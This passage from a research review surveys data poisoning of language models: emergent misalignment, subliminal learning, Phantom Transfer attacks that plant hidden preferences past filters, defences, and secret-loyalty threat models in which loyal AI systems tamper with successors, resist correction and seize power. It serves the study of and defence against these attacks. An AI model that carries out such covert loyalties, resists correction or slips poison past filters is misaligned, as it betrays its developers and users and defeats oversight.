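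Other work suggests that text filters work better with more guidance on what to look for. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gave a language-model classifier hints about which kinds of content predict later misalignment. The researchers filtered 1,000 real conversations that had already passed content moderation, then trained four models on the results. The classifier with hints led to the least misalignment in all four models, tying with the plain classifier in one. Removing half the conversations at random was the worst option for three of the models, so the benefit does not come from having less data.

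A filter can also fail because it checks the wrong text. In one experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model wrote its own answers and learnt from a misaligned teacher's assessment of them. A judge first removed every visibly misaligned answer (15% to 20% of the total). The students were still as misaligned as those trained without the filter, at 34% to 40% depending on the model. The harmful signal came from the teacher's assessments, which the judge did not examine.

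Replacing bad answers may work better than removing them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, mixed bad medical advice with ordinary conversations and chose a quarter of the bad examples in advance. Replacing the answers in those examples with correct ones reduced misalignment more than deleting the examples. Deleting a bad example only removes training towards the reckless character, while correcting it also adds training towards the careful one. A defender still has to find the bad examples, and Epifano's tool for finding them failed its test on new data.

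### How easily the change reverses

Further training quickly reduces broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after more training.

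Training on clean data after the poisoned data also leaves less misalignment than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the code-like layout, misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, compared with more than 20% for the mixtures and zero for the original model.

Misalignment may be harder to reverse after more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on programming tasks. After safety training on conversations, the models no longer showed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when they worked as agents.

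Some developers keep the bad examples in the data but try to prevent the change through inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training prompts that excuses the bad behaviour, so that learning it is less likely to change the model's general character. MacDiarmid's team reported that this cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the Hitler data, and most of the models almost never gave Hitler's name when tested without the added instruction. Restoring the instruction brought the name back in nearly every answer, and some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought it back.

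Emergent misalignment spreads to unrelated subjects further than any other planted change described so far, and in its original form it needs no trigger. These are two of the three signs of a changed value. It does poorly on the third, because about a hundred good examples can undo most of it. If the persona account is right, this is unsurprising, because pretraining taught the model to play both the villain and the helpful assistant, and a little fine-tuning can switch it from either one to the other.

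## Hidden preferences in harmless-looking text: eleven filters tested

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, an effect called subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Most of the data that causes emergent misalignment contains a fault that an expert could find, such as insecure code or dangerous advice, but subliminal learning can happen without any such fault.

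### Preferences passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. Afterwards, the student often names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, in the GPT-4.1 series and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model.

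*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that a student can inherit misalignment from its teacher in the same way, even after filtering has removed every meaningful trace of it from the text. This could happen without an attacker, because companies routinely train new models on the output of older ones.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different model families. When Qwen trained on text from GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why a shared origin matters. Their proof assumes that the teacher and student start with the same parameters and that training then changes the teacher's slightly. Under those conditions, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher. The proof does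 not determine how much any particular preference will change.

Transfer may not be limited to models of the same family. One experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used a fixed misaligned teacher and varied which model wrote the harmless-looking training text. Each of these models was first misaligned on the same data as the teacher. Transfer was strongest when the text came from the teacher's own family, but was still substantial when it came from other models.

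Nief and colleagues found the original effect in more animals than Cloud's team had, but they also found that it was fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own weights, *W*₀, unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *α* scales the addition, and the rank *r* limits how complex the addition can be. The effect grew with rank and then shrank. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

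The effect also depended on the model's standing instruction. At rank 32, removing Qwen's default instruction during the test reduced the score from 50.4% to 12.9%. A developer who trains with one instruction and deploys the model with another might therefore see little of the preference.

### Poisoned answers and poisoned rewards

An outside attacker would find it hard to use subliminal learning if the method needs a teacher built from the victim's own base model. But an employee has access to that model, and so does a misaligned AI system that the company uses to write training data or grade answers. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) simulated both kinds of insider in a preprint, *Insider Training*. They tried to make Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, fond of turkeys or of the United Kingdom during training meant to shorten its answers.

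For the attack on fine-tuning data, the researchers told Gemma to favour the target and had it write 10,000 brief answers, then removed any that openly referred to the target. For the attack on rewards, a program scored the model's answers for brevity, and a grader added a point for praise of the target and subtracted one for criticism. A separate grader rewarded coherence. Because the model could earn the extra point only by mentioning the target, the researchers also replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited it to mention the target.

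The researchers asked each model to name its favourite animal or country, and to choose between the target (turkeys or the UK) and an alternative. The original model never named either target as its favourite and chose the target in about 20% of comparisons. After 120 training steps, both poisoned answers and poisoned rewards had raised that share above 40% for both targets. Only the poisoned answers about the UK and the poisoned rewards for turkeys made the target a frequent favourite. Poisoned rewards worked when 25% of the prompts were poisoned, whereas poisoned answers needed 75%.

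The researchers then applied four treatments to the data before training. One removed 10% of examples at random. A judge model checked for suspicious themes, and a word-frequency filter checked for unusually common words. A semantic filter converted each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed examples that were more similar to the suspect data than to clean data.

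The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each treatment removed and, in brackets, the share of clean examples. The datasets of poisoned answers contained no clean examples. For the UK, the researchers tested the reward attack both with prompts they had written and with prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

| Treatment | Answers, turkeys | Answers, UK | Rewards, turkeys | Rewards, UK, written prompts | Rewards, UK, existing prompts |
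|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| Judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

No filter clearly detected the poisoned answers, and filtering them did not noticeably weaken the preference. The semantic filter caught 68% of the poisoned prompts in the reward attack for turkeys, and all three filters weakened that attack more than random removal did.

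The reward attack was easier to catch because of its prompts. A data filter checks the prompts before training, without the grader's scores, so it can't detect that the grader is biased. Turkeys appear in only 0.1% of Alpaca's examples, so a group of prompts about them stands out. The UK appears in 2.2%, and the filters caught few of the prompts about it. If a target already came up often in ordinary prompts, an attacker might not need to add more, and the data would then contain nothing for a filter to catch.

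In a turkey dataset with 125 poisoned prompts out of 500, the semantic filter would leave about 40 of the poisoned prompts, lowering the poison rate from 25% to roughly 10%. This drop probably explains why the filter worked, since the attack was stronger at higher poison rates.

For the UK, scores also fell after filtering, but they fell about as much after random removal, which should not have weakened the attack. For the written prompts, filtering with the judge gave the lowest comparison score, 14% compared with 31% after random removal, even though both removed 7% of the poison. Reinforcement learning also varies considerably from run to run, so the researchers do not claim that the filters stopped the UK attacks.

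They also found that low false-positive rates did not carry over to other kinds of clean data. They set the word-frequency filter to remove 10% of ordinary clean examples, then tested it on a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. It removed 77.6% of these requests, while the semantic filter, set to the same target, removed 13.6%.

### Phantom Transfer without a filter

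Draganov and the same three colleagues then tested the fine-tuning attack more thoroughly in their 2026 paper *Phantom Transfer*. They used 52,000 Alpaca prompts and four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the UK. For each target, a teacher model told to favour it wrote short answers to the prompts, and the researchers removed those with a detectable reference to the target. They call the targets arbitrary choices that show the attack works on different subjects.

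The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an open model. The researchers asked each trained model roughly 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. The attack success rate is the share of answers that name the target.

With Gemma's data, the 16 combinations of student and target averaged 51%, compared with 0.25% for the clean controls. The models rarely named the target when asked for their least favourite, so they had not simply learned to repeat the name.

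Unlike Cloud's original effect, this one passed easily between model families. GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's data reached 80% for Catholicism and 84% for Reagan. Later runs added three students, two of them from other families. Qwen3-14B scored 96% for Reagan and 12% for Catholicism, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 74% and 40%. Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning from numbers in Llama 3.1.

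Some attacks failed even without a filter. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, no student model gave Stalin as its answer more than 2% of the time, perhaps because GPT-4.1 did not adopt a Stalin-loving character. In a wider test with 30 public figures, the attack produced a preference of at least ten percentage points for only six figures in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models, and for 11 in the 27-billion-parameter model. It tended to work better for people the model already favored, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela.

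### Filters with and without knowledge of the attack

The researchers tested 11 treatments, counting random removal, and applied six of them to every student and target. The word-frequency filter and the judge each had an uninformed version, which looked for anything suspicious without guidance, and an informed version, which was given the same kind of inside information as when these two filters caught all the Hitler data. For paraphrasing, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer.

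None of the word-frequency filters or judges caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge caught at most 1.2%, less than the 7.8% of examples it removed from a clean dataset. The uninformed word-frequency filter mostly reacted to irrelevant features, such as code formatting.

The informed judge caught a few real hints, but most of the poisoned answers contained none. It removed one answer from the UK dataset that listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party. The paraphrasing model changed the phrase to "trash bags".

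The filters' failure here is specific to this kind of poison, since they can work on more conventional kinds. Even the uninformed versions removed every poisoned example from a public backdoor dataset. An informed judge given the codebook for two hidden encodings found all the encoded answers without removing any ordinary ones.

The next table gives attack success rates for GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's data. The last column averages over all four students and all four targets.

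| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.25% |
| Unfiltered | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% | 51% |
| Random removal | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% | 53% |
| Judge, uninformed | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% | 48% |
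| Paraphrasing | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% | 36% |

Paraphrasing helped most, but the preference remained strong. Using random removal as the unfiltered baseline, the formula gives the share of the Catholicism effect that it removed:

share removed = 1 − (0.44 − 0.02) / (0.64 − 0.02) = 1 − 0.42/0.62 ≈ 32%

For the informed judge, the result is 1 − 0.64/0.62, or about −3%. The two rates differ by a single answer out of 50, so the negative share does not mean that the judge made the poison stronger.

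The results depend heavily on the baseline. Measured against the real unfiltered run, which scored 80%, paraphrasing reduced the effect by 46% and the judge by 18%, but random removal also reduced it by 21%. For Stalin, random removal doubled the score. Each score comes from one training run, so a difference of 15 points can be due to chance. Random removal also discarded 10% of the Catholicism dataset, while the judge discarded only 1.4%.

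The averages are more reliable. Compared with random removal, paraphrasing reduced the average effect by about 36% and the informed judge reduced it by about 14%. Compared with the unfiltered runs, the reductions were 29% and 6%.

### Embedding filters and the classifier

The researchers tried the five remaining filters only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four convert every prompt and answer into an embedding and look for unusual examples. Activation clustering looks for a separate group, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for examples that lie far out along unusual directions, and isolation forest looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. The fifth is a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison.

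| Target | Unfiltered | Random removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| UK | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, and it also recognised the Stalin data best. On held-out examples, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed examples and false alarms, was 0.60 for Stalin and between 0.26 and 0.42 for the other poisons. Its overall accuracy was 40% according to the appendix and roughly 30% according to the main text. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%.

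Filtering left 9,346 examples in the Stalin dataset. The smaller size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the UK dataset shrank to 4,266 examples and still produced a preference in 36% of answers. But the researchers can't rule this out, because they didn't remove the same number of Stalin examples at random for comparison. A real defender would not have 12,000 labelled examples of the attacker's poison.

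### Why the share of poison matters

In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. This makes the test unusually hard for any filter that removes examples. If *r* is the poison rate before filtering, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then the rate after filtering is:

*r*′ = *r*(1 − *t*) / [*r*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]

When *r* is 1, *r*′ is also 1 for any *t* below 1, so a filter that caught 90% of the poison would leave a smaller dataset made up entirely of poison. The embedding filters also struggle because they look for examples that differ from the majority, and here the majority is poisoned.

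The filters would probably have failed on mixed data too, because they barely distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. If half the data were poisoned, a filter that removed 5% of the poisoned examples and 4% of the clean ones would lower the poisoned share only from 50% to 49.7%.

Draganov and colleagues used half-clean data for a backdoor version, in which a preference for Catholicism appears mainly when the prompt is about Reagan. All four student models learned the preference, and it persisted despite both paraphrasing and the informed judge. The trigger was imprecise, since prompts about the United States also increased mentions of Catholicism, though by less.

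They tested the effect of dilution by mixing poisoned and clean examples in datasets of 5,000 and 10,000. Two sets that were 40% poisoned, one with 2,000 poisoned examples and the other with 4,000, had about the same effect. The effect therefore depended on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned examples, unlike the result for backdoors, where the number needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. This comparison covers only a doubling of the dataset, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

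A plausible reason for the difference is that this preference has no trigger. The poison slightly shifts how the model answers ordinary prompts, and clean answers to similar prompts shift it back, whereas they rarely undo a backdoor. A defender could therefore weaken the attack by adding enough trustworthy data, although obtaining that data may be the main difficulty. An attacker would need to control a large share of the fine-tuning data, which is easier for an insider or a data supplier than for someone posting on the web.

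### How the preference might travel

Cloud's theorem cannot explain transfer from Gemma to GPT-4.1, because those models do not share starting parameters. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar pretraining text. A teacher model with a preference for Britain may use faintly British words and framings, and any student model that has learned the same associations could respond to them.

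Two results fit this explanation. First, most of the preference survived paraphrasing, which keeps the content and much of the framing. Second, the preference was much stronger when the poisoned answers came from more open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a teacher's leanings. Gemma named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts.

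Another result is harder to explain. The researchers made a different teacher favour the target by adding a direction to its internal activations instead of instructing it in words. In most cases, students trained on its unfiltered answers, which openly praised the target, named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time. If only the amount of favourable sentiment mattered, these answers should have worked better than the filtered data. Nobody has identified which features of the text carry the preference.

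### Limits of the test

The training made models answer as briefly as possible, so the results apply most directly to datasets where short answers would not seem odd. Brevity also helps hide the poison, because a two-word answer gives a reader little to examine. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the examples themselves, but they did not test whether human reviewers could find a pattern across many of them.

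Training on poisoned data also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers and 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 scored 70% after clean answers and 50% to 64% after poisoned ones. The losses were smaller when GPT-4.1, rather than Gemma, was the teacher. A developer who knew what score to expect from clean data might become suspicious, even without finding any poisoned examples.

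The researchers trained their open models with LoRA at rank 8, and OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. Full fine-tuning eliminated subliminal learning from numbers, so Phantom Transfer would need to be tested with full fine-tuning before anyone could assume it works in a developer's main training run.

The results are limited evidence about a model's values. The standard preference needs no trigger and appears on questions unlike anything in the training data, but the researchers mostly tested it by asking the model for a favourite. They did not measure whether a model that names the UK would favour British interests when advising a customer or writing a policy, or whether the preference survives later clean training. The method can also change what a model says about itself, though this does not show that it changes the model's goals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poisoned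 data raised claims of being conscious to 56%, compared with 16% after clean training.

### Defences that compare several sources

Newer defences have had more success against the original form of subliminal learning. Some rely on the finding that a few tokens carry most of the signal. When teachers with different biases write number sequences by always choosing the most probable token, their outputs are nearly identical except at a small set of divergence tokens. Weckbecker and colleagues found that these made up about 10% of their data, and that excluding them from training was the most effective filter overall. To identify them, a defender has to compare the teacher with others that have different preferences, and a defender facing an unknown attacker may not have such teachers.

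Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a defense that doesn't require identifying the hidden preference. They assume a developer buys data for the same task from several independent suppliers. They fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data, have these models jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and train a new model on those answers. This counts as a data filter because it replaces the original examples before the final model is trained.

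The models combine their predictions one token at a time. In the simplest version, the score of a possible next token *v* is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it:

*s*(*v*) = min(*p*₁(*v*), *p*₂(*v*), …, *p*ₘ(*v*))

The researchers then rescale the scores to add up to 1. A supplier who raises the probability of one word cannot raise that word's score unless the other models also give it a high probability. A stricter version starts from the original model's probabilities and changes one only if fine-tuning moved it in the same direction in every model.

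Narang and colleagues tested the stricter version with two datasets that both taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. Pooling the two datasets instead preserved more of the unwanted preferences.

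The method fails if enough suppliers share the same fault. In another experiment, the researchers required agreement from only three of four models, and bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one poisoned source to 36 in 80 with three. One attacker could cause this by posing as several suppliers. Mixing teachers also gives no protection if they all have the same preference. When Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on an equal mixture of Gemma's and GPT-4.1's poisoned answers, it still named the UK and Catholicism 44% of the time each.

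Egan and colleagues look for the preference in the trained weights instead of the text. They have one suspect teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each. Every copy should acquire the hidden preference to about the same degree, while the skills it learns vary with the task. If *Δ̄* is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how the changes differ between copies, the direction of the preference is approximately:

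*û* = *S*⁻¹*Δ̄* / ‖*S*⁻¹*Δ̄*‖

Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the copies disagree. The researchers then amplify what remains until the model mentions the preference in unrelated conversations, so they can identify it. They report recovering animal preferences this way in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and removing them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden preference, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the preference is not useful for the tasks and appears consistently across them. Phantom Transfer may not be consistent enough, since its strength depended so much on how open-ended the prompts were. Weckbecker, Narang and Egan and their colleagues all used animal preferences to test their defences against subliminal learning, so it is not yet known whether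 any of these defences works on text that carries a preference between unrelated models.

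## Secret loyalties: a proposal for testing planted goals

A model with a secret loyalty would covertly pursue one actor's interests while appearing to work normally. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues call this actor the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The principal could be a state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power to tamper with a model. A model that has learnt to name the United Kingdom as its favourite country doesn't necessarily have a secret loyalty, because it may do nothing else for Britain.

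The summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds to the definition that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If so, the case does not meet the definition, but a planted loyalty might look similar from outside.

### Why a goal is harder to plant than a response

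Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely the model looks for chances to act and how freely it chooses what to do.

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts only after a trigger | It issues one particular command | It looks for any way to help the principal |
| The model judges when to act | It adds the same security flaw whenever it expects nobody to notice | It looks for any way to help the principal, in all its work |

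The backdoored command-line agents belong in the top left cell, because the attacker chose both the trigger and the command in advance. In the bottom right cell, the attacker supplies only a goal. The model must have learned what the principal wants, and it has to detect when a task affects those interests, estimate the risk of discovery and select a useful action. No set of poisoned examples could cover every situation, so the model has to generalise from those in its training data. Such a loyalty would also be the clearest case of a changed value, because it would affect unrelated tasks without a trigger.

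The attacker also needs the model to learn the intended goal. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Dave Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader, but only in conversations that touch on topics like Korea or sanctions. Training might instead produce a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would soon notice. Banerjee doubts that this will stop attackers, because planted preferences have so far behaved as intended in experiments. The Phantom Transfer backdoor is a partial exception because its trigger is imprecise.

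Later training is another obstacle. An attacker who poisons the data nine months into a year-long training run needs the loyalty to survive the last three months. Banerjee argues that the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction, or poison the data near the end. Even then, the loyalty would have to survive further training, because companies keep training their models after release.

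### Three threats

Tom Davidson proposed a way to study these attacks in a January 2026 note for Forethought, which labels it as rough and open to revision. He is most concerned about three of them:

- A constant loyalty needs no password. Once AI systems do nearly all AI research, a loyal model could tamper with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most capable systems would serve the principal, and they could seize power.
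- A password loyalty stays inactive until the model reads a password. An insider could introduce the password after release, and copies of the model could pass it to one another before tampering with their successors.
- A password that removes safeguards makes the model obey whatever instructions follow. The model has no goal of its own, but an insider could use it to help plant a loyalty in a later model.

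Davidson is much less worried about the last attack, though he thinks it may be the hardest to prevent. It requires only a simple change in behaviour, and Souly and colleagues have already planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning.

### With and without a record of the training data

In Davidson's experiments, a red team poisons a model and a blue team tries to stop it. The blue team's options depend on what security an AI company is assumed to have.

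| Setting | Company records all training data | Company prevents anyone from swapping the model | Company examines the trained model | Davidson's suggested share of new research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 40% |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes | about 55% |
| Plan C | No | No | Yes | about 5% |

In Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything the model trains on. The blue team can filter the data before training, search the record afterwards for clues about what to test, or both. In Plan B, the blue team can only examine the finished model, so Davidson allows it some help, such as more computing power, the right to act last, or a hint about which goal the red team planted.

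A hint is somewhat realistic because few people could both plant a loyalty and benefit from it. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 counting every insider with access to training. Checking them all would still require an accurate test. If the test had a 1% false alarm rate for each name, checking 2,000 names on a clean model would produce an average of 20 false alarms.

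Davidson expects companies to have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI systems will have made the engineering easier. He still gives slightly more effort to Plan B, because it is the more likely setting if superhuman AI arrives within a few years and because it carries more risk. He doesn't consider Plan B a sensible long-term solution.

### How the rounds work

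Each team adapts while the other's methods stay fixed:

1. The blue team sets up the best filters and examination methods in current use, as far as the setting allows, and then stops changing them.
2. The red team looks for the most worrying attack that gets past them. If it fails, the organisers give it more power in stages. It may add large amounts of poison at any point in training, then make repeated attempts against the fixed defences, then study the model's internals partway through training.
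3. When an attack succeeds, the red team stops changing it and the blue team looks for a defence.
4. If the blue team now wins reliably, its new methods become the standard and the red team starts again. If it can't, the organisers extend its powers in small steps, for example by keeping details of the filter secret from the red team.

For Plan A, Davidson would start with the password that removes safeguards, because it is the easiest attack and the setting is hard for the red team. For Plan B, he would start with a password loyalty and probably skip the extra powers for the red team, because the red team already has the advantage.

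The red team wins if its model avoids detection and then misbehaves in use. For the password that removes safeguards, misbehaving means obeying instructions the model should refuse. For loyalties, Davidson recommends accepting a harmless stand-in, such as printing a fixed sentence, so experimenters can study detection without building a dangerous model. They could also count the security flaws the model adds to code.

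Passwords make the red team's task easier, because it can enter the password itself once the model is in use. A constant loyalty has to appear in situations that the red team did not foresee and stay hidden during the blue team's tests. If the blue team knew exactly what situations the model would face in use, it could test the model on them. A fair contest therefore has to keep both teams partly ignorant of those situations, and Davidson lists building a test environment that does this as an open problem.

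### What the contest adds to a two-stage test

A two-stage test measures one filter against one set of poison, so it can't show whether an attacker who studied the filter would get past it, or whether a defender who studied the attack could catch it next time. Draganov and colleagues came closest to testing the defender's side when they kept their poison fixed and gave some of their filters more information about it. They did not then let an attacker respond to those filters.

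Giving out powers in steps also helps show which one matters. If the red team wins only after repeated attempts against a fixed filter, a company has a reason to keep the filter's details secret. If the blue team loses to an attack in Plan B but stops the same attack in Plan A, the company has a reason to start recording its data. Davidson wants methods that also work against attacks the blue team has never seen. He warns against false positives because most training runs will contain no poison.

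However, a win or a loss is a cruder measure than the share of an effect that a filter removes. In Plan A, the blue team could win because the filter removed the poison, because the team's examination exposed the loyalty, or because the attack would have failed anyway. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to run a full two-stage test, with a clean control, in every round. This would be expensive, but without it they would learn little about filters in particular.

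### Can training data plant a lasting goal?

Researchers have already produced narrow secret loyalties in small models by fine-tuning them, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. The agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal. Through the training programme MATS, Kwon and Lamerton offer a research project that will also explore, among other questions, how broad a planted loyalty can be (MATS, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*).

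People who think a broad loyalty would be easy to plant argue that a large model has already learned what it needs from pretraining. A prompt telling it to secretly serve a well-known government would not have to explain what that government wants or how a disloyal employee behaves. The pretraining data is also full of advertisers, propagandists and others who hide their motives. Poisoned data would only have to connect the assistant to this pattern, much as 90 harmless biographical answers were enough to make a model adopt a Hitler persona.

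Their opponents accept that the model has this knowledge but deny that the knowledge gives it a lasting tendency to act on it. Imitating a known character after a trigger is much simpler than planning for someone's benefit in new situations. A model trained to help a government's supporters in conversation might not act for that government when it later writes software for a rival army. On this view, even blatant poison might need far more examples to plant a loyalty than to plant a backdoor with a fixed response.

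Recent experiments give each side some support. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight frontier models for investment recommendations at a fictional company, in 5,757 trials. It concludes that the models favoured the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. Models can evidently work out what would benefit a person and act on it. But this bias came from the model's place in the organisation, not from poisoned training data, so it might disappear if the model reported to someone else.

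*Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect a user's interests openly while dealing with other parties. Training in general skills did not make the agents loyal. The researchers think this is partly because such training never requires a model to judge whose interests it represents. They also found signs that guarding information and resisting manipulation are separate problems, even when both arise in the same training run. If so, an attacker might have to teach a model several dispositions rather than one. Neither experiment measured how many poisoned examples it would take to plant a covert loyalty.

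The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a loyalty affects how much a filter has to catch. If a loyalty took 5,000 examples (an invented figure) and the attacker planted 10,000, a filter would have to catch just over half of them, compared with more than 97.5% if 250 were enough. The poison might also be easier to recognise if it had to describe the principal and what the principal wants. Filters would lose this advantage if something like Phantom Transfer, which most filters could hardly detect, could plant a goal and not only a liking.

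A direct experiment would plant a fixed response and a broad loyalty in copies of the same model, varying the number of poisoned examples used for each. It would test the loyalty on tasks unlike the training examples and compare how the model treats the principal with how it treats similar actors. Repeating the test after more training on clean data would show whether the loyalty lasts.

### The wider research agenda

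Kwon and colleagues propose building test models with secret loyalties of varying breadth and checking how well existing defences work on them. They would also study which attacks are practical, including ones that split the poison between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks harmless. Finally, they ask whether an attacker could compromise the safety systems themselves, and whether a developer could find and remove a loyalty after training.

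The question about safety systems also applies to data filters, since many filters are trained models. A poisoned filter could let through the data it was meant to stop. The agenda cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and others in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

Some of this work has begun. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* (2026), a participant's account, describes a research competition that Apart Research held on 24–26 July 2026. The organisers supplied small models with planted loyalties, and participants could work on attacks, defences, evaluation, new test models or policy. Nobody appears to have published a full run of Davidson's contest, or an experiment that trains a broad loyalty into a model with and without a data filter.

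### Objections and replies

A fair criticism is that the worst outcomes depend on AI systems far more capable than those in the experiments. Davidson agrees, and expects the danger to arise when AI matches human experts at AI research. But he argues that defenders need practice before then, that experiments can help predict when an attack will become feasible, and that companies need time to build a system for recording their data. Banerjee expects the risk to become serious within a few years. Present-day experiments can test only parts of these forecasts.

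Attackers may also have easier options than poisoning. Davidson suspects that most frontier companies are in the position of Plan C, where an insider could replace a widely used model with one openly trained or instructed to be loyal. *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) lists tampering with a model's standing instructions as another route. A table of possible attackers in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists poisoning public datasets as the only option for terrorists, but lists direct access to a company's training data and infrastructure for insiders. So the attackers best placed to plant a complicated loyalty are often the ones who could avoid poisoning. Davidson argues that ordinary security can close the easier routes, and that poisoning then becomes more important. He gives Plan C little research effort because better machine-learning methods would not help there.

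Loyalties that researchers build for tests may not resemble real ones. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, one developer's online collection, contains small models that favour a brand of soft drink or call *Shrek* the best film. A method that detects these might miss a model that plans carefully on behalf of a government. Davidson's harmless stand-ins have the same weakness, since printing a fixed sentence takes no planning. His contest partly addresses this by making the red team search for new attacks, and Kwon and colleagues want test models ranging from fixed responses to broad goals. But defenders can't practise on models with broad goals if nobody can yet build them.

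More realistic test models could also teach attackers. When a reader of the agenda raised this, one of its authors replied that researchers could build such models and publish what they learn without describing how they made the models. The author wants mature defences before real attacks arrive and knows no better way to develop them than artificial tests.
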